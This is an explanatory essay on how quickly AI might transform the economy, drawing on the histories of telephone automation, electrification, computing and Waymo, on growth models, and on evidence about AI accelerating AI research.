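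The slow finish depends on that assumption too. When Farboodi and colleagues let people save and invest in more machines, better machines raise output, higher output pays for more machines, and both produce more data. If all tasks are alike, as this version assumes, full automation arrives at a finite date and output grows without limit as the date approaches. Output in a real economy could not do that because it would be limited by land, energy and raw materials, which the model leaves out. Still, the result shows that scarce data alone would not guarantee a slow finish if firms could build computers and robots quickly enough.

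Farboodi and colleagues also assume that people need much less data than machines to learn a task. People would lose that advantage if AI could learn a job by doing it, which Patel considers the decisive ability. A system that learned a new task from a few examples would not have to wait for data to build up, so AI could take over the remaining tasks much faster than the formula implies.

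## What happened when earlier technologies gained their last missing part?

In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine that connected telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which served nearly 80% of American telephones by the 1930s, did not close its last hand-operated exchange until 1978. Electric motors, computers and driverless cars also worked in some form long before they had much effect. For each, we can ask what was still missing and how quickly output and employment changed once it arrived.

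### What AT&T lacked besides a switch

AT&T tested automatic switches in the early 1900s and found that they neither saved much money nor gave better service than operators. The machines caught up on speed and accuracy during the following decade, and AT&T connected its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. But a good switch was only one of the missing parts. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes dozens of other changes that the company had to make. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers who couldn't get through. To do without them, AT&T needed new handsets, new directories, maintenance staff, prices that regulators would accept, and customers who knew how to dial.

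Some of the missing parts were small. In large cities, callers gave the operator the name of an exchange and four digits, but a dial had only digits. AT&T matched letters to the numbers on the dial so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might not have been feasible without this.

They also built a model of how such connections can block automation. A firm has several activities, such as billing and repairs. Each activity involves a task of its own and one task that all of them share, such as switching calls. The cost of an activity per unit of output is

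g = 1 − ½α(s + a) − βm

where s is 1 if a machine does the shared task, a is 1 if a machine does the activity's own task, and m is 1 if both tasks are done in the same way, by people or by machines. The saving from automating both tasks is α, and the saving from having them match is β.

Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. If people do everything, each activity costs 0.85. If the firm automates only the shared task, the switchboard, the cost rises 6% to 0.90 because the machine doesn't fit the work around it. If the firm automates everything, the cost falls by nearly a quarter, to 0.65. This is Barnett's argument applied to a single firm. The firm also pays a fixed cost for each task it automates, so automating everything is worthwhile only if it has enough customers. Feigenbaum and Gross don't estimate β for AT&T, so the model offers a possible explanation for the company's delay but doesn't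 show how much of the delay came from this mismatch.

### Overnight in each city, sixty years in the country

AT&T's local companies usually spent two or three years preparing an exchange for dial service, then switched it over in a few minutes. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared cities of up to 100,000 people, which usually changed over all at once, with similar cities that had not yet changed over. The number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 50 to 80% immediately after the changeover. Older operators were more likely to stay, because long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies still needed people with experience.

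The country as a whole changed much more slowly. About 32% of the telephones in AT&T's system had dials by 1930, and 60% by 1940. Neighbouring cities sometimes switched many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not do so until 1939. The timing depended mainly on a city's size. By 1940, dial service had reached at least part of 98% of the 50 largest cities in the earlier study, but only 7% of those outside the largest 500.

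Size mattered so much because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. A town with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible connections, and a city with 45,000 has about a billion. If the cost of manual service rises in proportion to possible connections, as Feigenbaum and Gross assume, automation saves the city about 2,000 times as much as the town, although it has only 45 times as many subscribers. Small exchanges had to wait until the equipment improved or the town grew. AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly probably wasn't the main cause of the delay, since state-owned telephone services in the United Kingdom and Australia took 64 and 79 years to go from their first automatic exchange to their last manual one.

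National employment of telephone operators did not track the sudden local falls or the spread of dial service. A commonly quoted peak of about 180,000 operators around 1930 counts only those in the telephone industry and considers only the years up to 1940. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex* is one of a set of tables that also include operators in hotels, hospitals and other businesses.

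| Year | Operators in all American industries |
|---|---|
| 1920 | 190,000 |
| 1930 | 249,000 |
| 1940 | 214,000 |
| 1950 | 367,000 |
| 1960 | 372,000 |
| 1970 | 420,000 |

Half a century after AT&T began to automate, the United States had more than twice as many telephone operators as at the start. Machines handled most local calls, but people made many more calls of every kind, and some still needed an operator. The occupation's size in 1970 was a very poor guide to its prospects.

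The number of telephone operators fell when machines could handle the remaining calls. Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, recounts that in 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker thought the decline in operators' relative importance might be nearly over. She doubted that any machine in the foreseeable future could handle the variety of calls that were left, such as conference calls and directory requests. AT&T's system installed its first permanent electronic exchange in 1965. By Price's figures, which are lower than the census figures and probably cover fewer employers, the number of operators fell from just under 250,000 in 1960 to 40,000 in 1984. This drop of about 7% a year was fast for an occupation, but it was spread over two decades.

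Feigenbaum and Gross found that dial telephone service had little effect on productivity, so a city could lose most of its young operators overnight with little change in output. Young women who entered the labour market later were as likely to have jobs as those before them, often in offices and restaurants. The operators who lost their jobs did worse, and those who had been over 25 were about seven percentage points less likely to be working at the next census than similar operators in cities that had kept their switchboards.

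### Electric motors in factories built for steam

The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in American industry until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* The economic historian Paul David explained much of the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factories lacked cheap power from central stations and, above all, buildings and working methods suited to electric motors.

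In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Owners arranged the machines around the shafts, often on several floors, to keep them close to the engine. Many of the first factories to use electricity replaced the engine with a large motor but kept the shafts. They saved some fuel but worked much as before. The larger gain came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order they were used, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

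Few owners would tear down a profitable factory to do this, so the new design spread mainly as firms built new plants. *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* (Rinehart, 2024) quotes David's judgment that the change "did not acquire real momentum in the United States until after 1914-17".

David reported that annual productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the previous decade. An extra five percentage points a year for ten years would leave productivity 63% higher than it would otherwise have been. David also found that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of the increase in growth, though the true share is uncertain because industries that installed more motors may also have modernised in other ways. The 1920s increase is still the best historical example of a productivity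 gain that arrived late and then quickly.

The surge is much harder to see in national output. If manufacturing made up a quarter of the economy, the half of the surge that David linked to motors would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to national growth. That gain is substantial, but a boom or a recession could easily hide it. The surge also lasted a decade, as firms rebuilt one plant after another, and it came about 40 years after the first power station. Electrification supports the idea that early results can be a poor guide to later ones, but it gives little reason to expect those later results within a year or two.

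### A hundred million times the computing power

Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. If that increase took 50 years, computing power grew by about 45% a year. American income per person grew by about 2% a year, as it had since the 1870s, so it rose only about 2.7-fold over those 50 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become might well have predicted that most workers would be obsolete by now.

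Each use of computers needed its own complements, so no single missing part held computers back. When shops adopted barcode scanners in the 1970s, for instance, they also needed suppliers to print the codes, software to track the stock and staff who knew how to use both. These arrived at different times in different industries. Households also adopted computers slowly. According to Inference Magazine, home computers took 30 years to reach half of homes, as electric lighting had.

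Computer prices also fell faster than computer use grew, so computers' share of American business income shrank. Faster calculation adds little once deciding what to calculate is the slow part of the job.

Computers may have achieved a lot even though growth stayed steady. Jones suggests that great inventions may be what kept growth from falling. If growth would have been 1.5% a year without computers instead of 2%, then computers made people about 28% richer after 50 years, even though the growth rate never rose. We can't tell from total output whether this happened or whether computers did nothing and growth would have stayed at 2% anyway.

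The comparison gives strong reason not to infer economic growth from technical growth. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a technology gains its last missing ability, because computers became vastly better at calculation but still lacked many other abilities, and nobody has yet observed an economy in which machines gained those too.

### Taking the driver out of the car

Until a self-driving taxi company can remove the safety driver, who sits at the wheel in case the software fails, it pays a driver's wage on top of the cost of the technology. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Jones uses a 2005 race for driverless vehicles, held 15 years earlier by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, as a starting point for the technology.

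The first four figures below come from announcements by Waymo and Alphabet, and the last from Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). All are round numbers, so the pace in the last column is approximate.

| Date | Rides a week | Weekly rides added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 17,000 |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | 17,000 |
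| February 2026 | 400,000 | 17,000 |
| November 2026 | over 500,000 | at least 11,000 |

After Waymo removed the driver, its service took more than three years to reach 50,000 rides a week, so the removal did not produce a jump. Since then, Waymo has added roughly the same number of weekly rides each month. Rides doubled in three months, then in six, then in twelve, whereas compound growth would have kept the doubling time the same.

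A steady supply of new cars would produce that pattern. If each car gives 25 rides a day, adding 17,000 weekly rides each month takes about 100 more cars a month. The time it takes to get permits and open new cities could also produce it, and we can't tell from the ride counts alone which limit matters most. At half a million rides a week, Waymo gives about one ride a year for every 13 Americans, so its effect on national output and employment is still tiny.

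Waymo's safety record partly supports the "uneven skills" argument that driverless cars would far outdo people at some parts of driving. Waymo calculates that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But even a large improvement per mile can't suddenly make a country's roads much safer while so few miles are driverless.

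Waymo can also lose ground quickly. On November 11, 2026, California banned its driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a section closed for construction and one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then suspended driverless freeway trips nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued rides on city streets. When cars share software, a fault in one state is a reason to stop in all of them, so setbacks, like gains, can happen everywhere at once.

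### How rare large leaps are

Four cases are too few to show how often technologies jump ahead. The fullest count comes from AI Impacts' survey of 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. It found a jump equal to at least ten years of earlier progress in 20 of the trends, and one equal to more than 100 years in 15. In total, it found 88 jumps of at least ten years, from 63 separate events. Many of these jumps depended on how the researchers drew the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that only ten events clearly and abruptly produced more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate.

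Those totals make leaps look far more common than they are, because the researchers went looking for them. AI Impacts (2015) calls its figures a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends contain discontinuities. If the researchers had chosen their 38 trends from 1,000, and the other 962 contained no large jump, the true share with a large jump would be 1.5%, not the 39% in the sample. Nobody knows the real size of the pool. Someone involved in the survey wrote in a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities* that the survey wasn't designed to measure how common discontinuities are overall.

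The survey also covers the performance of technologies, such as ship size or explosive force, not national output. Economic effects have usually been much smoother. Inference Magazine puts the steam engine's contribution to productivity growth in the mid-nineteenth century at 0.2% a year for 20 years and 0.38% a year for the next 20, or about 12% over the 40 years.

The four cases are biased the other way, towards slow adoption, because economists study telephone switching and factory motors largely to explain why they took so long. Feigenbaum and Gross name several technologies that spread quickly. Farmers adopted hybrid corn fast wherever it suited local conditions, and doctors rapidly took up vaccines and antibiotics in the mid-twentieth century, with large effects on public health. Neither farmers nor doctors had to reorganise their work to use these technologies. How much else has to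 change seems to be the better guide to how fast a technology spreads, and it can differ greatly between two uses of the same technology.

The four cases are also limited as evidence because each technology did a narrow range of work. A telephone switch could not keep accounts, so we can learn little from its arrival about the effect of adding an ability that thousands of different jobs need. Although the cases are good evidence about how a single workflow changes, they are weak evidence about whether many could change together.

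### What copying would have changed at AT&T

Copying software is much cheaper than building a telephone exchange. The last place AT&T automated was Santa Catalina Island in California. It had only about 2,000 residents, so the cost of a mechanical switch was spread over few calls. If AT&T could have copied the switch for almost nothing, the island might have had it as soon as Los Angeles did, and much of the 60-year gap between automating large and small exchanges would have disappeared.

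AT&T had to print directories, persuade regulators and teach people to dial, and copying alone would not have done any of this. But the company needed many of those changes only because its switch couldn't understand speech. Price compares the early operator to an intelligent assistant with voice recognition. Operators knew their regular customers by name, took messages and would try to find someone around town who wasn't answering. A machine that could take the same spoken requests would have been close to Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker, because it would have needed no dial, no new numbering system and no lessons for customers.

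AT&T's history is therefore a good guide to AI that firms must rearrange their work to use, but a poor one to AI that can take over a job as it stands. Waymo falls in between. Its cars use ordinary roads, its passengers need no training, and the company can copy its software at will, but every ride takes up time in a physical car. An AI bookkeeper would need only computing power and access to the firm's accounts, so its use could spread much faster than Waymo's if there were enough chips to run it.

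## What do models of the whole economy predict?

No past technology has taken over most kinds of work, so economists build models of the whole economy to estimate what would happen if machines did, in research as well as production. These models generally predict that output could grow extremely fast once machines can do everything. They differ on whether that point is years or decades away, and on what would limit growth afterwards.

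### Machines that improve faster than workers

Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American data since 1950. It works as follows.

1. Output requires many tasks, and σ between them is 0.3, so plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another.
2. A machine or a worker can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper.
3. The economy spends a constant share of its output on research, which produces ideas. Ideas make machines much better and workers slightly better.
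4. As machines improve, they become cheaper than workers at more tasks. Output rises, which pays for more research, which improves the machines again.

Research in this model uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so machines take over both at the same rate.

American business productivity grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks by 3.6 percentage points a year more than workers did at theirs. Machines and other capital earned 35% of income, so this advantage added 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 points, to annual productivity growth. Everything else, including workers getting better at their tasks, contributed about −0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti find a low figure for workers plausible, because a graduate today without a computer probably writes essays little better than a graduate did in 1950.

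They also calculate that productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. This is because better machines add little when workers' tasks hold output back.

Much of this depends on the pace of past automation, a figure that came from ChatGPT. If the true pace was half that, the estimated advantage of machines over workers falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Other research supports the finding that σ is below 1, but the pace of past automation is much less certain.

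### A slow scenario and a fast one

In the slow scenario, machines keep improving at their past pace in American business as a whole. The January 2026 version of the paper by Jones and Tonetti put output only 4% above what steady growth would give in 2040, and 19% above in 2060. The gains are smaller in the March version, where growth rises from 2% a year to just 2.5% by 2075. That would add about 2% to output by 2040 and 7% by 2060. The paper's text gives a gain of 13% by 2060, but that figure seems to be for 2075. Slides that Jones presented in May 2026 raise the March figures slightly.

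The fast scenario assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers. Jones calls this "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The table compares the March paper with the May slides.

| Year | Growth, March | Growth, May | Income against 2% trend, March | Income against 2% trend, May |
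|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.2% | 4.7% | 1 | 1 |
| 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% | 2.4 | 3.2 |

An economy growing 13% a year doubles in less than six years. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, but the result shows that nothing in the model stops growth once no essential task needs a person.

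The simulation of the fast scenario begins in 2020 with growth above 4%, about twice the actual rate, so its dates shouldn't be taken literally. The 13% figure is better read as the growth rate 20 years after the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry. If that started in 2026, the same curve would reach 13% in about 2046.

Growth in the fast scenario rises by roughly half a percentage point a year in the 2030s. That would transform the economy, but through smooth acceleration rather than a jump. The model could hardly produce a jump, since it assumes that machines improve smoothly and overtake workers at one task after another. It doesn't allow for a single ability that lets machines do thousands of tasks in the same month.

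### Why growth rises late, and what sets the date

The earlier formula for output when machines do a share of tasks for free implies a simple rule for growth. If workers get better at their tasks by h% a year, and machines take over x% of the *remaining* tasks each year, income per person grows by roughly

h + x/(1 − σ)

per cent a year. The same rule holds approximately in Jones and Tonetti's model, provided that machines' share of income stays steady. With h at 0.5, the value they assume, each growth rate requires the following pace of automation.

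| Growth in income per person | x if σ = 0.2 | x if σ = 0.3 | x if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| 13% a year | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| 30% a year | 24% | 21% | 15% |

American businesses have automated about 1.7% of their remaining tasks each year. At that rate, automating half of them takes about 40 years. For growth to reach 13%, businesses would have to automate half of the remaining tasks every eight years. Growth in the model rises late because automation takes a long time to speed up that much.

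The feedback from output to research determines whether automation speeds up at all. Jones and Tonetti measure this feedback with a number, Φ. When total output rises by 1%, the extra research it funds eventually raises output per person by Φ%. In the slow scenario, Φ is 0.95. Population growth of 1% a year then leads to another 0.95% of growth, which leads to another 0.90%, and so on. Together these add up to growth of 20% a year, of which 19 points are growth per person, but the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. In the fast scenario, Φ is 2.06, so each round of feedback is bigger than the last and growth has no upper limit.

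Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula for Φ implies that the slow scenario would lead to runaway growth if σ were just above 0.32. This would make very little difference by 2040, because growth would at first still be close to 2%, but the effect would be enormous in the very long run.

Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last tasks. In one case, 3% of tasks always need a person. In another, machines eventually take over every task. In an intermediate case, the share left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth ends up slow in the first case and explosive in the second. Yet in the slow scenario, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so even decades of growth statistics would not show whether machines will eventually do every task.

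AI could also cause a sudden economic loss. Jones points out that weak links delay AI's benefits but may hasten its harms, since damage to one link can stop the whole chain. For example, someone who used AI to disable the financial system could reduce output within days.

### The dispute over inputs

Dominic Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that nothing in the model is specific to AI. The model has one general stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, whereas real companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold output back. It has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. Its parameters come from more than 40 years of data, most of it from before modern AI.

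The last objection could change the answer most. In Jones and Tonetti's model, ideas get harder to find. When the stock of ideas doubles, the economy needs eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. Coey suggests that AI could make earlier work easier to search and recombine. If a doubling required only four times as much research, Φ in the slow scenario would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually run away. Nobody has measured whether AI does this. Coey mentions only anecdotes, and accepts that suggesting extensions to a model is much easier than building one that includes them.

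Coey also proposes adding "digital workers" as an input alongside machines and people. This would change less than it appears to, because the model already lets machines replace people completely at any task. A digital worker is in effect a machine that has become good at a great many tasks. The important factors are how quickly these workers improve and how quickly companies can add more of them.

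The blogger behind Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model's structure but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fast scenario. The difference comes almost entirely from assumptions about robots. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and reads the slow scenario as putting this in the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, could hardly reflect recent progress in AI that transfers what it learns from one task to another.

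The table of automation rates supports the blog's claim that the pace of automation matters more than σ. Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the required pace by less than half, but 30% growth requires more than six times the pace that 5% growth does. The sources also differ on σ (the blog gives Jones's value as 0.2, while the March paper uses 0.3), but this matters less because σ has the smaller effect.

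However, Bayesian Investor goes too far in suggesting that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. The blog also forecasts other limits after 2030, such as energy. If energy can't grow as fast as everything else, a low σ makes that shortage as restrictive as a shortage of workers. The forecast also requires robots to be cheap and numerous soon after they become capable, which depends on factories as much as on AI.

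### When computing power does the work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models where the economy ends up rather than when it gets there. The model assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Work is a *bottleneck* if output can't keep growing unless there is more of that work or its value rises without limit. Growing food and producing energy are likely examples. Other work is *supplementary*, meaning that the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo's examples include literature, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

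Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work in this model. If people alone did some of it, the amount would stay fixed while computers did more and more of everything else, and the imbalance would hold output back. Once machines do some of every bottleneck, computing power and people add together instead of limiting each other. Leaving out supplementary work that only people do, output becomes

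Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace the people, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. When Q is much larger than H, doubling the computing power nearly doubles output.

The change can be rapid even if AI gains no new abilities. Suppose every task takes the same amount of computing, workers can switch freely between tasks, and computers can at first do 1% as much work as people. If computing power then doubles every year, growth is as follows.

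| Years after the start | Computers' work compared with people's | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | 16% | 14% |
| 6 | 64% | 39% |
| 8 | 256% | 72% |

In this example, the last missing capability arrived before year 0, but output took off about five years later, when there were enough chips. Barnett assumes that the economic effect follows soon after the final capability, but Restrepo's model shows how scarce computing power could delay it.

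The delay could be long. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, the world's computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The world's computing capacity has grown a great deal since that estimate was made in 2023, and AI may need far less computing than a brain for many jobs. Even so, the comparison shows that when AI becomes capable of doing any job, there would not immediately be enough computing for it to do all of them.

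Restrepo's model doesn't produce runaway growth even when machines do all scientific research. Technology then advances at a pace set by the growth of computing power, which the model takes as given. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, higher output pays for more and better machines, and that loop allows growth to keep rising. Since companies do spend more on chips when they expect AI to earn more, Restrepo's assumption is better suited to describing the economy's long-run state than how quickly it gets there.

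In the model, people keep working and on average earn more than before AGI, but nobody can earn more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. As output grows, labour's share of it falls towards zero. An economy could therefore grow explosively and avoid mass unemployment, yet bring little benefit to people who live on wages.

### Research fields that speed one another up

A model that Tom Davidson and co-authors published in May 2026 covers several fields of research that feed into one another. It treats AI research separately, which Coey complains that Jones and Tonetti's model does not do. If machines do all the research on AI software and only 5% of the work elsewhere, the model predicts runaway growth within six years.

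Links between fields can produce runaway growth that no single field could sustain alone. Suppose a 10% improvement in software eventually leads to a further 8% improvement in software and 3% in chips, while a 10% improvement in chips leads to a further 8% in chips and 3% in software. In isolation, each field's gains would shrink with every round. But if both fields improve by 10%, each then gains 8% from itself and 3% from the other, or about 11% in total. The next round brings about 12%, and the gains keep growing.

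*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, describes a model of the whole economy in which runaway growth can occur despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. It also summarises Benjamin Jones's opposing argument that hard-to-improve research steps limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas.

The two sides agree about more than their conclusions suggest. Jones and Tonetti automate research and production together, so tasks such as caring for patients keep slowing the feedback. Davidson and co-authors fully automate software research first, so slow tasks in the rest of the economy can no longer hold it back. Their scenario is the relevant one if AI will soon be able to do every part of AI research, but if people stay necessary for even a small part, its progress will look much more like the slow scenario.

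### Could AI research be the first workflow with no weak link?

AI research is a good candidate for full automation. Laboratories can test results quickly, as Patel pointed out. Researchers also do nearly all of the work on computers, and the company that builds the AI can let it work alone without needing customers, regulators or suppliers to agree.

Evidence from Google DeepMind suggests that people are still a weak link. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

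The 88% is a share of changes, not of hours, so it overstates how much people hold up the work if a person now spends one minute on a change that used to take a day. But someone still has to be available for nearly nine changes in ten, so the company can't yet run thousands of times as many projects without more staff. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, describes the situation differently. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026).

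At Anthropic, the apparent benefit of AI is smaller on measures closer to research progress. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in merged lines of code with its model Mythos. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, and a separate survey by METR found a factor of about two. METR notes that both reports include strong cautions about these self-reported gains, and that research productivity is hard to infer from the amount of code produced. In one Anthropic survey, four of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher with three months' work on the tools around it.

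In a post in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual Anthropic researcher can do. Even if he is right, the company's progress may not have doubled, since it also depends on computing power and on decisions that coding agents don't make. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd similarly concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

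Most of these reports are months old, and the AI models have changed since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### What OpenAI's record shows

The strongest sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI. In November 2026 it published the *pretraining loss* of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, measured before the model is trained to be an assistant.

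Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is about seven times as fast. At the new rate, nine months of progress equal more than five years at the old one, which puts OpenAI between four and five years ahead of its old trend. AI Impacts would not yet count this as a moderate discontinuity, but it would become one in the second half of 2027 if the new rate continued.

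The data don't show why the loss fell faster. In gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*, a user of the forum LessWrong offers an explanation in which AI plays no special role. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it fixed the problem and released a model that incorporated two years of ordinary human research. It then had plenty of unused computing power to train larger models in quick succession.

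Rough arithmetic shows that this could account for the whole change. If all of the earlier fall in loss happened in half of the period, OpenAI's normal pace was 0.044 a year. Two missed years and nine ordinary months at that pace come to 0.121, close to the 0.117 that the measured pace since February gives over nine months. The match assumes that the loss was flat for two years, so it doesn't prove that gw is right, but the drop is small enough for people to have caused it.

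The two explanations make different predictions for 2027. If OpenAI was catching up, the loss should soon fall more slowly, because a company can release a backlog only once. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the loss should keep falling as fast or faster. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that AI could help bring a burst of new training methods as early as 2027. His forecast implies that AI's main effect on pretraining research is still to come.

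Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. Lorica points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A company's progress could therefore be much faster or slower than the change in its models' loss suggests.

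This helps reconcile OpenAI's record with DeepMind's. DeepMind tracked the abilities of finished models, while OpenAI published a measure of the first stage of training, and the two companies may have been at different points in their cycles. The blogger nostalgebraist describes such a difference in timing between OpenAI and Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. On a broad index of benchmarks, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Many people instead credit AI coding agents for Anthropic's speedup, but OpenAI's came before such agents were much use.

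### Experiments need chips

Even if AI did every part of a researcher's job, it would still need computers to test its ideas. Training a large model can occupy a data centre for months, and even a thousand brilliant researchers would have to wait until the run finishes to learn the result. Inference Magazine criticises most work on explosive growth for ignoring such practical constraints inside AI laboratories.

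How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research work and computing power. The table shows how many times faster research would go if AI supplied more research work, assuming the two are equally important and the supply of computing power is fixed.

| Amount of research work | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 8 times | 1.34 | 1.78 | 2.83 |
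| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited |

If σ is 0.3, a laboratory that automated all of its researchers would progress only about a third faster, while if σ is 1, nothing would limit how fast it could progress. A low σ would explain how AI could write most of DeepMind's code without noticeably speeding up DeepMind's progress.

Researchers can partly make up for scarce computing by choosing experiments better, testing ideas on small models and catching mistakes before long runs. They can also discover methods that need less computing for the same result. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member, posting as Tenobrus, who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research has come from such efficiency gains. If AI doubled the amount of research work and halved the computing each experiment required, research would go twice as fast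 whatever the value of σ.

Efficient methods found on small models may not work on large ones, however, and someone has to pay for a large run to find out. Todd sees signs that the price of computing has been rising, as would happen if algorithms were improving faster than the supply of chips was growing. We would expect the price of a weak link to rise. Higher prices also give chipmakers a reason to build more factories, which makes AI research depend again on physical work that software alone can't do.

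## Are AI's abilities rising abruptly or evenly across tasks?

Jones and Tonetti assume that machines overtake workers at one task after another, while under Barnett's argument, gaining a single missing ability could open up many tasks at once. Researchers can partly test which view is closer to the truth by giving successive AI models the same set of thousands of tasks.

The largest such test of ordinary work comes from MIT. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI is progressing like a rising tide, getting somewhat better at almost everything each year. In the alternative pattern, a crashing wave, AI would go from nearly always failing at a set of tasks to nearly always succeeding within a short time.

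### Sixty thousand ratings

Mertens and colleagues selected 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks in the American government's database of occupations, keeping those on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least a tenth of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, about 150 words long. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 completed these examples, and people with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

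Across all models, 60% of answers scored 7 or more, meaning that a manager would accept them without edits. Half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

The length of the task made surprisingly little difference. Starting from 60% success, a task ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. Newer models also improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and in most types of occupation. (Larger models had a different kind of advantage over smaller ones, which was greatest on short tasks.)

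### How steep is a wave?

The difference between a wave and a tide comes down to one number in the formula that Mertens and colleagues fitted to the ratings:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀(T)

Here p is the chance that an answer is acceptable, T is how long the task takes a person, and α sets the general level of success. The slope, β, measures how quickly the odds of success, p/(1 − p), fall as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues estimate a slope of −0.27, so a tenfold increase in length cuts the odds by about a quarter. When they applied the same formula to the software and research tasks that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had used at METR, the slope was −1.08, so a tenfold increase cuts the odds by about two-thirds.

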